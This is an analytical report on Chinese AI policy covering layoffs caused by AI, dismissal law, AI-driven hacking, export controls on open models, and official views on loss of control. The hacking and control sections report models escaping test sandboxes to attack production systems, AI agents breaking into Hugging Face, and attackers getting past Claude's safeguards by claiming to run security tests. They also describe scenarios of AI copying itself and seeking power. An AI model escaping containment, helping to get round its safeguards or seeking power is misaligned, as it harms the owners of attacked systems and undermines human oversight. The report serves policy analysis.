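The buffer period has attracted the most attention but is one of the weakest measures. The name suggests a fixed time between a warning and a dismissal, but the guidelines don't specify a length, pay terms, or whether the employer may dismiss people at the end. Zhang Ying's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal commentary, still considers the phrase important. The phrase amounts to an official admission that new technology may not automatically create enough equally good jobs for the people it displaces.

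The measure closest to a requirement is the risk assessment in fields subject to market-access review, generally those where a business needs government permission to operate. Officials reviewing a large robotaxi project would probably have to consider what would happen to the drivers. A company doesn't need permission to give its accounting department AI agents, so that project would fall under the looser instruction for other fields. If this reading is right, the strictest measure in the guidelines would not cover most automated remote work.

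Even where the assessment provision applies, the guidelines do not define a "large" shock, set a method for assessing it or specify a penalty. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to fill these gaps within a year or two, and advises companies to start recording how their AI projects affect jobs. Keeping such records is a reasonable precaution, though Beijing has not promised to make the assessments binding on all employers.

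Much of the document is about creating jobs. It supports loans for qualifying AI companies that hire, recognition for new occupations such as AI trainer, and data-labelling businesses in the poorer central and western provinces. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that the guidelines aim to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market. He thinks workers can adapt if change is gradual. On his account, the government accepts automation and is mainly trying to control its speed.

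Retraining may not help as many people as the guidelines imply. In June 2026 the online retailer JD.com announced a plan to send 700,000 front-line workers in batches to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. JD.com expects robots to replace its couriers eventually. Zhang Ying reports that robot maintenance would provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people trained. Most employers have less money for retraining than JD.com does.

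### The Liu and Zhou cases

Chinese employers can't dismiss staff at will. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026), the main lawful grounds are agreement, misconduct, incompetence and a major change the employer could not have foreseen. Employers who replace people with AI have tried to use the last ground. Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law allows dismissal when a "material change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform. The employer must first try to agree new terms with the worker. If they can't agree, the employer may dismiss the worker with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, and must also pay severance.

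Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year, citing changed circumstances, and he won his claim for unlawful dismissal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the decision came from labour arbitration, not a court. Workers normally have to go through arbitration before a court will hear a labour dispute.

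Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* puts Liu's award at 791,815 yuan. The site is obscure and Mint's account of the case gives no figure, but the sum is plausible. It would imply a salary of about 25,500 yuan a month, given 15 and a half years of service and the doubled rate for unlawful dismissal.

The arbitrators' reasoning, as reported by Huanqiu, the website of *Global Times*, relied on guidance for labour disputes in Beijing. For a change in circumstances to count under that guidance:

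1. It must have happened after the parties signed the contract.
2. They could not have foreseen it when they signed.
3. It must make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so costly that continuing would be clearly unfair.

Typical examples are natural disasters, or changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. The arbitrators said that employers can neither foresee nor resist such events. Liu's employer chose to adopt AI to compete, so it could not make him bear the ordinary risk of technological change.

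Zhou's job at a financial technology company was to check the answers that AI models gave to users, until AI took over that work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Zhou won in arbitration, and the company then lost its lawsuit in a district court and its appeal, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that introducing AI was a business decision and that the alternative post was not a reasonable offer.

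He received just over 260,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. This is about ten months' pay, which would correspond to five years' service at the doubled rate. Mint reports that he had worked there for more than a decade, so either Mint's figure is wrong or the reports leave out part of the calculation.

The judgment protects workers less than headlines such as Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) suggest, because the court did not stop the company from using AI or make it take Zhou back. The court published the case just before International Workers' Day, in a set about protecting "AI enterprises and workers", according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). One judgment does not formally bind other Chinese courts, but judges and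 employers pay attention to the cases that courts publicise. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) calls this case an implicit warning to employers.

A third case, from Guangzhou, suggests how an employer might win. A company replaced a graphic designer named Wei with AI drawing software. According to Zhang Ying, the court noted that the company still employed another kind of designer, had not trained Wei to work with AI, and had negotiated with him only about leaving. An employer that had abolished all its design jobs and seriously tried to retrain him would have had a better defence. But under the Beijing arbitrators' reasoning, that employer should still lose, because it would have chosen to adopt AI.

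Employers could also cite Article 41 of the law, which lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for collective layoffs, provided the company still needs to cut staff after changing their contracts. This procedure applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. The company must explain its plan to the union or the staff 30 days ahead and report it to the labour bureau. So a company might lawfully lay off a whole department because of AI, even though it could not lay off Liu alone for that reason. That may be why the ministry has been questioning large employers privately as well as relying on the courts.

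### What it costs to replace a worker

Severance in China is normally one month's wages for each year of service, based on the worker's average wage over the previous 12 months. For people who earn more than three times the local average, the law caps the monthly amount and counts at most 12 years of service. If the dismissal is unlawful and the worker doesn't return to the job, the employer pays double.

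Suppose a worker with ten years' service earns 20,000 yuan a month, which is below the cap in the richest cities. With social insurance and other contributions, she costs her employer 27,000. AI that does the whole job costs 3,000, so replacing her saves 24,000 a month.

- Lawful severance is 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 yuan, which the employer recovers in 200,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 8 months.
- Compensation for unlawful dismissal is 400,000 yuan, which it recovers in about 17 months.

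The penalty therefore delays the point at which automation pays by a little over eight months. A company that expects to use the software for three years would still come out ahead. The result depends heavily on length of service and on what the AI costs:

| Years of service | Monthly cost of AI (yuan) | Months to recover lawful severance | Months to recover doubled compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
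| 2 | 3,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

The rules thus protect an employee like Liu much better than a recent graduate. They also work better while AI is expensive. Testers limited Fable 5 to $150 a project. At that limit, 3,000 yuan would buy fewer than three projects a month, and most would fail. The example describes a cheaper and much more reliable product than anyone is known to sell today.

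In practice the expected penalty is lower, because some workers take the ordinary severance and leave. If half of those dismissed sued and won, the average payment in the example would be 300,000 yuan, and the employer would recover it in about a year. The employer also saves money during the legal process, before it has to pay the penalty. Zhou's company began using AI for his job in January 2025, and the court published its ruling on the appeal in April 2026. Over those 15 months the employer in the example would save 360,000 yuan, which is most of the penalty.

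The sum leaves out other risks to the employer. It may lose knowledge that the worker never wrote down, or need someone to check the AI's output. Bad publicity matters to a consumer brand, and labour officials annoyed by the dismissal can make trouble for the company on other matters. A dismissed worker can also claim her job back, with wages owed for the time in between, but such a claim is hard to win when the job no longer exists. These risks might matter more than the compensation to a large, well-known company, though a small software company could probably ignore most of them.

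### How employers avoid the rules

A company can avoid much of the penalty by not mentioning AI. It can cite poor performance, a reorganisation or shrinking business, or it can persuade the worker to sign a settlement. Zhang Ying argues that courts then look mainly at whether the company followed the right procedure. This rewards concealment, because an employer that admits replacing someone with AI is more likely to lose than one that calls it restructuring. The ministry's demand that employers prove AI was not involved may encourage more concealment by giving them another reason to prepare a different explanation.

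Partial automation is even harder to challenge. Zhang Ying gives the example of a job that ten people used to do and that three can now do with AI. The job still exists, so a court would not find an abolished post, and the company may let the other seven go at different times and for different stated reasons. If it keeps each round below both 20 people and 10% of its staff, it also avoids the procedure for collective layoffs.

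The cheapest way to cut staff is to stop hiring. If 15% of a company's office staff leave every year and it replaces none of them, its workforce falls by 30% in a little over two years. That would achieve the cut some employers described to the vice-premier without dismissing anyone. Managers at some Chinese tech companies told Mint that they had already reduced headcount in roles where AI had proved highly capable, and were less willing to hire and train inexperienced people. John Xie, co-founder of a Guangzhou software start-up, said his AI agents could replace interns and employees with up to two years' experience. These few accounts don't measure the whole industry, but they match the fall in vacancies that Bloomberg found.

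Court victories don't help people who were never hired. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who took an internship at an AI start-up in June and was soon asking on social media whether AI would replace her. She has no long service to be compensated for, and the start-up needs no legal reason to use software instead of hiring another intern.

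Fixed-term contracts and outsourcing also make it easier for employers to cut jobs they can automate. A company can usually let a worker's first contract expire without giving a reason, and pays severance only for the years worked. After two such contracts the worker can generally insist on a permanent one, so an employer planning to automate has good reason to let the worker go before then. A company that uses an outside call centre can cancel the service without dismissing anyone. The call centre then has to deal with the staff, and can truthfully cite the loss of a customer as the reason for any layoffs.

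Beijing can partly address this by monitoring headcounts instead of dismissals. The employment plan and the guidelines both call for shared data and early warnings, which could reveal hiring freezes that would never come before a court. But this monitoring gives the government no power to make private companies hire.

### Insurance funds and city budgets

The worked example also gives a rough idea of how much tax a city could gain from automation and how much the social insurance funds could lose. The employer makes 24,000 yuan a month more in profit and, at the standard 25% corporate tax rate, pays 6,000 more in tax, of which local governments keep 2,400. The pension system loses 4,800 a month in contributions, which are 16% of wages from employers and 8% from workers. If the worker draws an unemployment benefit of 2,000 a month, the pension and unemployment funds together are 6,800 worse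 off.

The city would gain less if competition forced the company to pass its savings on to customers, or if the company qualified for the lower tax rate for high-tech firms. The city would also lose its share of her income tax, and local shops would lose some of her spending.

Unemployment insurance was not designed for losses on this scale. Contributions have been around 1% of wages for most of the past decade, so at an average wage of 8,000 yuan a month, it takes 25 contributors to pay one person 2,000 yuan a month. About 245 million people are insured. On these assumptions, contributions total about 235 billion yuan a year, and ten million extra claimants would cost 240 billion. Ten million is only a seventh of the jobs that Bloomberg Economics considers threatened. If those ten million people also stopped paying into the pension system, it would lose about 230 billion yuan a year.

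These are rough figures, and many displaced workers would find other work, though often gig work with weaker coverage. The guidelines promise insured workers only what existing rules allow. Workers still unemployed when their benefits ran out might need minimum-income support, which local governments help to fund. The employment plan lets places "with the right conditions" set up reserves against unemployment, but a heavily indebted city is unlikely to have the money. Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, also calls for reform of the household registration system, which ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. Reform would help people move to where the work is, but would probably cost the receiving cities money.

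An official at the National Development and Reform Commission told reporters on 3 November that the commission would strengthen monitoring and the social safety net. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that he would not rule out official guidance on company layoffs. Chen Bo, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, thinks slowing the replacement of workers is more practical than predicting which new industries will employ them.

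Slowing replacement through compensation or subsidies would be very expensive once AI could do the whole job. In the example, compensation would have to exceed 1.44 million yuan, or 72 months' pay, to make replacing the worker unprofitable over five years. The present penalty is 20 months' pay. Paying the employer to keep her would take a subsidy of 24,000 yuan a month, which is more than her salary, so the state would do better to pay her directly.

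That leaves direct orders, such as requiring official approval for any dismissal linked to AI. Even with the State Council's backing, the labour ministry would have to stop companies from giving other reasons for dismissals. The harder it made dismissal, the more cautious companies would be about hiring graduates.

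## Whether AI hacking is treated as a threat, a weapon or both

Beijing has less time to prepare for AI hacking than for AI replacing office workers, because American models can already find serious flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies use. The same capability would help Chinese spies break into networks abroad. Chinese officials publicly discuss AI hacking only as a threat, but their rules on software flaws and their long reliance on hired hackers suggest that parts of the party-state also see it as a weapon.

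### From Mythos to the spy chief's warning

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let large companies such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase use the model to find and fix software flaws. No Chinese company took part.

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early Chinese reactions, found that few people loudly doubted the model's abilities and that the scepticism was mostly about Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company warning the world about a danger and then collecting protection money. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart noted that the story of a model too strong to release also helped Anthropic charge a high price for it.

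Security professionals were more alarmed. A researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that, if Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. Wen'an was exaggerating, but the serious point was that anyone who could talk to an AI might soon be able to carry out attacks that used to take an expert months.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese organizations would be shut out of Glasswing. Chinese finance, energy and health systems use a lot of open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, and Glasswing members would learn of those flaws first. This disadvantage is real but smaller than IDC implied, because anyone can install a fix to open-source software once it is public. China is most disadvantaged in the weeks before a fix comes out, and in Chinese-made software that no Glasswing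 member examines.

For several months, the only accounts of what officials thought came from unnamed people. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models, reported in July, were partly a response to Mythos, and the authorities had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In August Bloomberg reported that officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it for ordinary purposes. They were drafting countermeasures, including sanctions and listing American AI firms as restricted entities, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The Standard adds that officials had no immediate plan to use these measures and were preparing for American action against Chinese companies.

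The Next Web and The Standard both relayed Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't corroborate each other. Anyone briefing reporters a month before Xi's visit to Washington also had a reason to make Beijing look ready to retaliate. The threat was mild because Anthropic does no business in China.

Officials began speaking under their own names in September. On the 1st, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a press conference that frontier models had disrupted defences based on patching flaws and following fixed rules. According to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), she also said that models had escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems. She named no company, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents over the summer.

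On 13 September the Cyberspace Administration's magazine published an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used either against China (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber is a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI offered to vetted defenders in May (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Chen said such models put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk.

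Chen put hacking second on his list of AI risks. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he put political threats first, such as deepfakes and bots that spread rumours. The sixth risk was about war. In the Chinese text, he refers to the use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, and argues that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. That is the closest he came to describing AI as a weapon worth having, and he did not mention Chinese hacking.

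Chen proposed defensive remedies, which Lianhe Zaobao lists as a platform for supervising AI security, earlier warnings, prompt repair of flaws, and more work on Chinese chips and software. He did not ask for slower development. In the opening of the article, which Cowhig (2026) translated, Chen repeats Xi's line that China should mobilise national resources for AI and treat security as the baseline.

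Other officials learn from a minister's signed article what they may worry about openly, so such an article is better evidence of policy than the August briefings. But Chen's ministry gains money and authority when the leadership feels threatened, and his article doesn't show how much of his alarm the Politburo shares.

Outside experts think the worry is genuine. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that a small team in California claimed to have used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts. Many Chinese people use WeChat to pay for things and deal with government offices, so such an attack could cause the kind of disorder the Party fears. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told the news agency AFP that the effect of unsupervised AI agents on cybersecurity would rank very high among Beijing's concerns.

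### How China protects its networks

Chinese law makes the operators of critical information infrastructure responsible for most of the defence. Regulations from 2021 require each operator to set up a security office, vet staff in key posts, test its systems at least once a year and favour "secure and trustworthy" products. The government reviews purchases that could affect national security. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report serious incidents within an hour. That is fast compared with the 15.4 hours the median GPT-6.2 Astra run needed to take over a test network, but the hour starts only when somebody notices the attack.

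An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised the maximum fine for the worst failures, such as a critical network losing its main functions, to 10 million yuan. The managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Ten million yuan is a small sum for a large state bank, so the threat to its managers' careers probably matters more. The amended law also commits the state to supporting AI research, monitoring AI's risks and using AI to improve network security.

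Beijing is also pushing Chinese companies to replace foreign software. A 2022 directive known as Document 79 told state-owned companies to do so by 2027, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks.

This policy makes it harder for an American supplier to help American spies, but it doesn't remove software flaws. Most Chinese operating systems are built on Linux and inherit its weaknesses. Chinese-made programs had some protection because few foreign hackers bothered to study them, but with AI, studying them takes much less work. Palo Alto Networks later joined Glasswing and can now use Mythos to check its products for flaws, so companies that dropped those products lost that benefit.

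### Who sees newly found flaws

Regulations that took effect in September 2021 give the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws in software. They work as follows:

1. A company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the industry ministry's database within two days.
2. The ministry passes the report to a centre under the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
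3. The ministry encourages outside researchers to report flaws too, but does not oblige them to. They generally can't publish a flaw before a fix exists, and can't send unpublished details abroad to anyone except the product's maker.

Two days is usually too short to write and test a fix, so the database accumulates flaws that can still be exploited. A government can use such a list to warn hospitals and banks. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them, while China's rule covers flaws that perhaps nobody else has found.

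The ministry seems to expect more reporting than the two-day rule requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so on a plain reading the rule did not apply.

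The best evidence that spies can see the reports is *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council. They traced the reports from the ministry to CNCERT and found that CNCERT shares them with a branch of the Ministry of State Security. The recipients also include a university and a security company that had both worked with the army's hackers. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Neither Microsoft nor *Sleight of Hand* traced a particular flaw from the database to an attack. The security services very probably have access, but it is unclear how often they use it.

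Foreign companies have begun to act on that suspicion. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving Chinese members of its early-warning programme code that demonstrates new flaws, because Chinese law could require them to pass it on.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

If companies keep pace with new reports, the number of unfixed flaws in the database at any time is the number reported each month multiplied by the average number of months a fix takes. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

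| Flaws reported a month | Average months to fix | Unfixed flaws at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 |

A tenfold rise in discoveries thus produces a thirtyfold rise in unfixed flaws if the extra work also makes each fix take three times as long. The result is worse if companies can't keep pace. If they could fix only 500 of the 2,000 flaws found each month, the backlog would grow by 1,500 a month and reach 18,000 in a year.

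A bigger backlog would give Chinese hackers more flaws to choose from, but it would also make the database more valuable to steal. The officials who run it would need their own AI to work out which reports were urgent.

AI also changes the value of keeping a software flaw secret. A spy agency that holds back a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it soon. If an American model could find the same flaw next week in software that Chinese banks use, the agency would do better to have it fixed. This reasoning favours fixing flaws as long as both countries run the same software. It weakens as China replaces foreign software, because a flaw in a Microsoft product matters less to China once it stops using the product. By pushing that replacement, Document 79 could make hoarding flaws more attractive.

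Publishing a fix for a flaw is also risky, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In October a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, became public, and Xinhua credited AI with finding it in a headline. While governments and companies were downloading the fix and taking sites offline, attacks using the flaw rose into the millions.

Martin writes that by mid-September reports of new flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Attackers still have to choose a target, get in and use the access.

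### Spies, soldiers and contractors

The Ministry of State Security does much of China's foreign hacking for intelligence, through provincial bureaus that hire private companies. Files leaked in 2024 from one of these companies, i-Soon, showed it selling stolen data and hacking services to state security and the police. American prosecutors say it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries said three more Chinese companies had supplied both state security and army units.

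The army's Cyberspace Force handles military targets and wartime operations. American agencies say that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon spent years inside American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. They have not said publicly which Chinese service the group belongs to, and the services' work may overlap more than their assigned roles suggest.

AI probably suits the contractors best. They are paid by results, compete on price and can tolerate failures, so a model that tries many targets cheaply would raise their profits. An army that wants to switch off a port's computers on a particular day needs access that stays hidden until then, and an erratic AI agent could expose that access. Both would still want AI for finding software flaws, where a mistake does little harm.

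Some evidence suggests official interest beyond the contractors. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed training platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, possibly to train AI to help. The documents don't show that China has used AI in such an attack.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most detailed public case came from Anthropic, which said in November 2025 that it had detected a group using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations in mid-September. The targets of the group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The operators got round Claude's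 safeguards partly by claiming to be doing legitimate security tests. Claude also gave them false information, such as passwords that didn't work, which slowed them down.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that he was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking, which is how Beijing responds to nearly every such accusation.

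Some security experts doubted the report. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and benefits when people believe its models are powerful.

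Anthropic could read what the operators typed and what Claude did in response, but it published little to support its claim about who they worked for, so its account of the AI's role deserves more trust than that claim. If the claim is right, a group working for the Chinese state was using an American commercial model about a year before Chen warned about American models. The group may simply have preferred the best tool it could get, as Chinese programmers often do.

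A second case, from September 2026, is harder to classify. According to Martin, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or acting for themselves. Chinese rules would let them report the flaws to the ministry or to the product's maker, but not to anyone else abroad.

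### How close Chinese models are

The Chinese security company 360 claimed that its AI agent had found about 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes this as approaching the scale of the thousands Anthropic claimed.

Counting flaws is a poor way to compare 360's agent with Mythos, because a thousand minor bugs may be less useful to an attacker than one serious one. An agent can also find many flaws with an ordinary model by drawing on a company's existing tools and its staff's knowledge, and 360 has some of China's best flaw-hunters. Anthropic also reported its own count, but the AI Security Institute has independently tested Mythos on whole networks. Without a similar test of 360's agent, the company's claim is evidence of a serious effort, but not that its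 model is as good as Mythos.

In 2018 a researcher at 360 won a Chinese hacking contest with a way of breaking into iPhones. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that, according to American officials, Chinese hackers had used it to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw. The US government put 360 on its trade blacklist in 2020.

The AI Security Institute offers better evidence, estimating that leading Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a gap of that size would put an equivalent open model between August and November. None has clearly appeared. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites an American and British government analysis from the summer that rated the top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive ability. The institute warned that its estimate could not predict larger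 jumps, and Mythos may have been one.

Public tests may also become less informative. The institute can test only what Chinese companies release, and some have begun to weaken their models' hacking skills before release. A widening gap in 2027 might mean that China had fallen behind, or that its laboratories were withholding more from release. Beijing is unlikely to resolve this by accepting foreign test results. In Global Times' English version of her remarks, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang accuses unnamed countries of using misleading tests to discredit other countries' models.

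### Whether Beijing would let the models stay free to download

Chinese companies have gained a lot from giving models away, including users and attention abroad. Webster adds that companies short of chips can leave it to others to run the models. In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. An annex to the report covers the Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

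Open models help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to NDTV. Chinese defenders need open models even more, since they can't officially use Claude or ChatGPT.

But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Webster doubts that Beijing fears dissidents with open models, because anyone trying to reach a mass audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a cyber threat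 to Chinese interests could well change Beijing's mind, but in August he saw no sign that this had happened.

The first sign came two months later. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It would also require a licence to export the core technology of the strongest general models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need one if it met any of three tests:

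- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. No released Chinese model is known to have reached this level, and the largest are at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do.
- It ranks in the world's top ten, by overall performance or by some narrower measure.

The first two tests measure size, which is a poor guide to hacking skill. The AI Security Institute based its estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which both have fewer than two trillion parameters. The third test could cover models like these, but it doesn't specify who would do the ranking, so officials would have wide discretion. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final.

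The draft leaves unclear whether posting a model online counts as exporting it. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. To keep a model's weights inside China, Beijing would have to stop anyone from publishing them, even on a Chinese website, because foreigners could download them. Companies could still sell access to such a model inside China.

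Some companies are already taking precautions when they release models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking skills of theirs. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek said in December that it might stop publishing the weights of any model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field such as hacking, unless its own analysis, which no outsider would check, documented a margin of safety.

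Commercial motives may explain part of this. A company that keeps its best model closed can charge for it, and citing safety makes the company look better than citing money. Reducing a model's offensive skills is only a partial remedy, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training was a good balance of cost and effect but not a perfect one.

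A general ban on open models looks unlikely. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. Most likely, older and weaker models will stay freely available while companies quietly withhold or weaken those that are best at hacking. If criminals used a Chinese model in a large attack on a Chinese hospital network or payment system, Beijing would probably make this practice mandatory.

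The draft export rules would limit what foreigners can obtain but would not stop the Chinese state from using the same tools. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. The companies' own cuts to their models' abilities also affect Chinese users, but a laboratory could keep a fuller version and offer it to the security services.

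## Whether Chinese leaders and laboratories expect AI to automate AI research

The mobilisation view and the limits view both assume Chinese leaders believe that automated AI research would be dangerous or decisive, and that it could arrive within the few years officials plan for. Unless they believe both, Beijing has little reason to start a crash programme or to bargain with Washington for limits on the most advanced AI. Chinese officials and Party writers have published a good deal about the danger, but almost nothing about when automated AI research might arrive.

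### Xi's demand for human control

Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He also asked the authorities to watch for "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, roughly meaning flaws in the systems themselves and harm from their use. Safety was one of four points in the speech, according to a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, along with open cooperation on innovation, respect between civilisations and better global governance.

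We can infer little about what Xi expects from the sentence on human control, because it is a demand. A leader could make it whether he expected an automated AI researcher by 2028 or thought superhuman AI was a fantasy and had only armed drones or hospital software in mind. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* quotes a question from Xi that comes closer to the subject: "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" But he may only have meant better chatbots. His other questions were about algorithms in decision-making, ethics and unequal access to AI, and none was about machines that design their successors.

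Xi has also pressed for faster AI development. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a research academy under the industry ministry, wrote in *Qiushi* in May 2026 that Xi regards it as a strategic question for China. Xi wants AI kept under control too, and he has not said publicly whether speed or control should take priority if they conflict.

### A sudden leap in the regulators' frameworks

Regulators have been more specific. In September 2024 a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration published an AI safety framework, and an expanded version followed a year later. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 version does not rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and then competes with humans for control.

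The 2025 version adds a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence to the start of this scenario. It also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

The leap matters because it affects how much warning officials would get. If AI improves gradually, they can test each model, see what goes wrong and write a rule before the next one arrives, but this method fails if AI improves suddenly. A July 2026 commentary in the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, compares the method to building up a dam as the water rises.

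But the *Economic Observer* was writing about AI that improves itself, while the framework, as *The Straits Times* describes it, does not specify what would cause the leap. AI might cause one by doing research, but so might people who found a better training method. The framework therefore shows that regulators worry about a sudden jump in ability, but it is only weak evidence that they expect AI to cause it. It guides the committees that write standards and has no legal force.

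### Rules for AI agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that addresses a more immediate problem than automated AI research. Outlook India reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. They must also protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and should have the final say.

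"Operational loss of control" presumably covers an agent that deletes a company's records or spends its money without permission. That is very different from an AI system that nobody can shut down, but some of the same safeguards would help with both, because a good way of blocking an agent is useful whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent can't get round it.

Beijing has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, but companies may not sell products that fall short of a mandatory one. The standard could therefore give regulators the power to block sales of agents that don't meet it, which the safety frameworks never gave them.

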